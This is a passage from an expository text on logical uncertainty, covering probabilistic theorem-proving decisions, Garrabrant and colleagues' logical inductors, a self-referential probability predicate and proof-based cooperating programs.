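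The longer the search goes on without finding an open path, the more probable the claim becomes, because if the claim were false, the search would probably have found one by then. Horvitz and Klein ran the prover on 750 random problems of this size, and the claim was true in 30 percent of them. When it was false, the prover had a 20 percent chance of covering 40 percent of the paths without finding an open one.

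Out of 1,000 such problems, then, 300 claims are true, and all of these survive the first 40 percent of the search. Of the 700 false claims, 140 survive. A surviving claim is therefore true with probability 300/440, or about 0.68. In general, if p is the probability before the search and q is the chance that a false claim survives this long, the new probability is

p / (p + q(1 − p)).

Whether 0.68 is enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose a machine has to decide whether to start a pump, and the claim is that the controls keep the pressure below the limit. Starting the pump is worth 10 if the claim is true and −30 if it is false. Leaving it off is worth 0. Starting is the better choice if the probability is above a threshold:

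loss if false / (loss if false + gain if true) = 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75

At 0.68, the machine should leave the pump off. Horvitz and Klein also tried sorting the alternatives in each clause before the search, which exposed false claims sooner. With this change, the same amount of searching justifies starting the pump:

| | False claims that survive | Probability that the claim is true | Expected value of starting |
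|---|---|---|---|
| Without sorting | 20% | 0.68 | −2.7 |
| With sorting | 8% | 0.84 | 3.7 |

The machine can also continue searching. Suppose it does not sort the alternatives, and that a further search would reduce the share of false claims that survive from 20 to 10 percent. Of the 440 surviving claims, the machine would find 70 to be false and leave the pump off. It would start the pump in the other 370 cases, and the claim would be true in 300 of them. The average value over all 440 cases is (300 · 10 − 70 · 30)/440, or about 2. Since deciding now is worth 0, the machine should continue if the delay reduces the value by less than 2.

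These numbers apply to the pump only if its problem resembles the random ones. They also concern only whether the claim *follows* from the premises. If the premises contradict each other, there are no open paths, so the machine becomes more and more confident in any claim it checks.

The method does not extend easily to PA. In first-order logic, the program can always substitute further terms for a variable, so the search space keeps growing and the program can't calculate what fraction it has covered. Horvitz and Klein leave this case for later research.

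### Prices for mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a way to assign probabilities to all sentences of a language such as PA's and to improve them over time. They treat the probability of a sentence φ as the price of a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, anyone may buy or sell shares at that day's prices. Meanwhile, a theorem prover for PA or some other theory adds theorems to a list.

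A *trader* is a program that uses each day's prices to choose what to buy and sell. It is efficient if its running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the listed theorems under the laws for "and", "or" and "not". A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

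If a share of φ costs 30 cents and a share of ¬φ costs 50 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 80 cents. Exactly one of them will be worth $1, so the trader gains 20 cents without knowing what φ means. If such prices kept recurring, the trader could exploit the market, so a logical inductor must eventually avoid them.

To see how this applies to π, let the sentence for day n be "digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7". If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could buy one share at a time, wait for the theorem prover to settle it, and then buy another. About one share in ten would pay $1, so the trader would gain about 5 cents per share on average. A price of 15 cents would let it profit by selling. If no efficient trader can predict these digits any better, the price on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. (Garrabrant and colleagues use digit number n as their example, but a program can calculate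 that digit in polynomial time.)

An agent with such prices would take the bet on π. But the result concerns only the long run, so it does not guarantee a sensible price on the day the agent has to choose.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm lists all efficient traders and makes a copy of each for every whole-dollar budget, which the copy cannot overspend. It combines the copies into one large trader, giving less weight to those that come later in the list or have larger budgets. On day n, it sets prices at which the large trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The large trader's total gains therefore stay below $1, so it cannot exploit the market. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

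Suitable prices always exist because the traders must respond continuously, meaning that a tiny change in price has only a small effect on what they buy. Otherwise, traders could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, and no price would balance their orders. With continuous traders, the price of such sentences approaches 50 cents.

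*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares this to being questioned by a friend who has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80 percent. If you become confident in the claim, you should then doubt it, and if you doubt it, you should become confident again. The only stable probability is so close to 80 percent that you can't tell what the scanner will show.

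### What logical induction guarantees

Over time, the price of every sentence converges to $1 if the theory proves it, $0 if the theory refutes it, and a value strictly in between otherwise. If ZFC is sound, the price of "the 215-state machine never halts" converges to a value in between. No theorem guarantees that the price will be high enough for an agent to bet on the machine.

A logical inductor can also recognise theorems long before the theorem prover proves them. If an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long its proof is. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking results that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced without rigorous proofs. After confirming enough of them, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one.

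The prices also reflect a kind of self-trust. Roughly, given that its price for φ will be above 90 cents on some later day, a logical inductor's current price for φ is at least about 90 cents. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory such as PA cannot prove every instance of the corresponding principle, "if PA proves φ, then φ". The inductor's self-trust would also fail if the information about its later prices were exact. Take the sentence "my price for this sentence on that day will be below 90 cents". If the price will be above 90 cents, the sentence is false and should be worth nothing. The theorem avoids this by using slightly blurred information about later prices.

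All of this depends on the theory behind the theorem prover. If that theory is PA + ¬Con(PA), the price of "PA is inconsistent" goes to $1, even though the sentence is false. If the theory is inconsistent, the theorem prover eventually lists a contradiction. After that, no assignment of true and false to sentences is consistent with the list, so no trader counts as exploiting the market, whatever the prices are.

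Garrabrant and colleagues suggest extending the method to observations, though they leave this to future work. Some sentences would be reserved for the pixels of a webcam, so that the same prices cover mathematics and the physical world. The designer would enter only what the camera recorded, and the traders would have to discover regularities such as "the door usually opens after the robot pulls the lever". If the door failed to open, some prices would fall, but there would be no contradiction.

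### What it does not guarantee

Logical induction is far too slow to use. No program can calculate, for each theorem and each margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Such a program would let us decide whether PA proves a given sentence, which no program can do. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, try smaller and smaller margins, looking for a price that is still too low after the calculated day. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough.

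Users also have no obvious way to direct the computation towards a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes).

Counterfactuals also remain a problem. An agent asks what would follow from something false whenever it considers an action it will not take. A mathematician who was asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might have mentioned certain unusual elliptic curves. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, "1 would equal 2" has been a logically correct answer. A logical inductor may give reasonable answers to such questions before the theorem prover finds a proof, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee that it does.

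An agent could instead judge an action by the probability of each utility given that it takes that action. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays disturbed its hardware. If it took the best action, it would have reason to think it was damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset. The best action may therefore look worse than the inferior one, even though taking the best action would not cause any damage.

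### A probabilistic truth predicate

Tarski's theorem shows that no formula in the language of PA is true of exactly the true sentences of that language. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a theory can come much closer to describing its own *probabilities*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls this result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

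They add a symbol P to the language, so that P(⌜φ⌝) stands for the probability of φ, where φ may itself contain P. The probabilities have to satisfy the following condition for all fractions a and b:

If the probability of φ is strictly between a and b, then the sentence "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" has probability 1.

Consider a sentence G that is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 0.5. Suppose G has probability 0.4. Since 0.4 is between 0.3 and 0.5, the condition gives "0.3 < P(⌜G⌝) < 0.5" probability 1. But that sentence implies G, so G would also have probability 1, not 0.4. If G has probability 0.6, the same reasoning gives it probability 0. This rules out every value except 0.5. At 0.5, the condition requires certainty that P(⌜G⌝) is between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for any narrower range around 0.5, but it doesn't require certainty about which side of 0.5 P(⌜G⌝) is on, so there is no contradiction.

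A true/false predicate has no such room for error, but that room also lets the theory be slightly wrong about its own probabilities. Let H be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜H⌝) < 1. If H had probability below 1, the condition would give the sentence P(⌜H⌝) < 1 probability 1, and H would then have probability 1 too, a contradiction. So H has probability 1, and so does the equivalent but false sentence P(⌜H⌝) < 1. The theory also assigns probability 1 to P(⌜H⌝) being above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, so its error is smaller than any positive fraction.

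The proof shows that such probabilities exist but not how to compute them. Logical inductors have a similar property and are computable, though their estimates of their own prices become accurate only over time. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) instead keeps a truth predicate alongside the probabilities. On this view, the principle that an agent is certain of its own probabilities should be stated in terms of which probability statements are true.

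### Reasoners that write no proofs

Companies and most people make decisions without writing formal proofs, but *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) models institutions as programs that search for proofs. A company can read another's bylaws much as a program can read another's source code.

One of their programs, CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect. If k is 10, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof doesn't fit into ten characters. If k is a billion, it finds the proof and defects. Their results rely on several features of these programs:

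- Each program has an accurate copy of the other's source code.
- The proof language can describe any program. PA can do this, so the two programs don't have to use the same programming language.
- The proof checker is sound, so a program never acts on a proof of something false.
- The proof system is reasonably efficient, and the length limit is high enough for the proofs that matter.

Critch and colleagues use programs that search through possible proofs in alphabetical order for simplicity, and they expect the same results from programs that search more cleverly. They only conjecture that there is a version of the results that applies more easily to human institutions.

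The analogy is weakest where the results depend on Löb's theorem. Suppose two companies each adopt the rule "share our patents if our lawyers conclude that the other company will share theirs". If the lawyers' conclusions satisfied the derivability conditions C1 to C3, the argument for cooperation by proof would apply, and both companies would share. But lawyers can accept φ and φ → ψ without concluding ψ, which violates C2. They may also dismiss the argument as circular, and then neither company shares.

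A more general objection is that real reasoners revise their premises and tolerate inconsistency, as Harman said of people. A company whose bylaws contradict each other about pensions does not conclude that the other company will both share its patents and keep them to itself. Results that depend on a contradiction proving everything therefore do not apply to such a company.

A reasoner that can revise its conclusions can also eventually be right about questions it cannot settle by proof. For example, a program can run a given Turing machine and answer "it never halts" until the machine halts, then change its answer to "it halts". It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is correct for every machine, including those that ZFC cannot settle. This does not contradict Turing's theorem, because the program never indicates that an answer is final. For the five-state machine that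 Marxen and Buntrock found, it would give anyone who relied on it the wrong answer for more than 47 million steps.
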